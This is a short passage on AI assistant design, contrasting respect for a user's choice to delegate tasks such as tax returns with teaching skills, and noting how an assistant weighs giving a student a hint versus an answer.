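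Helping people make their own decisions is different from helping them learn to do a task. A user may sensibly decide to always delegate their tax returns, and an assistant that respects this decision won't make them better at taxes. An assistant applying the companies' principles to a student who asks for an answer still has to estimate whether the student will need the skill later and whether a hint would be enough.
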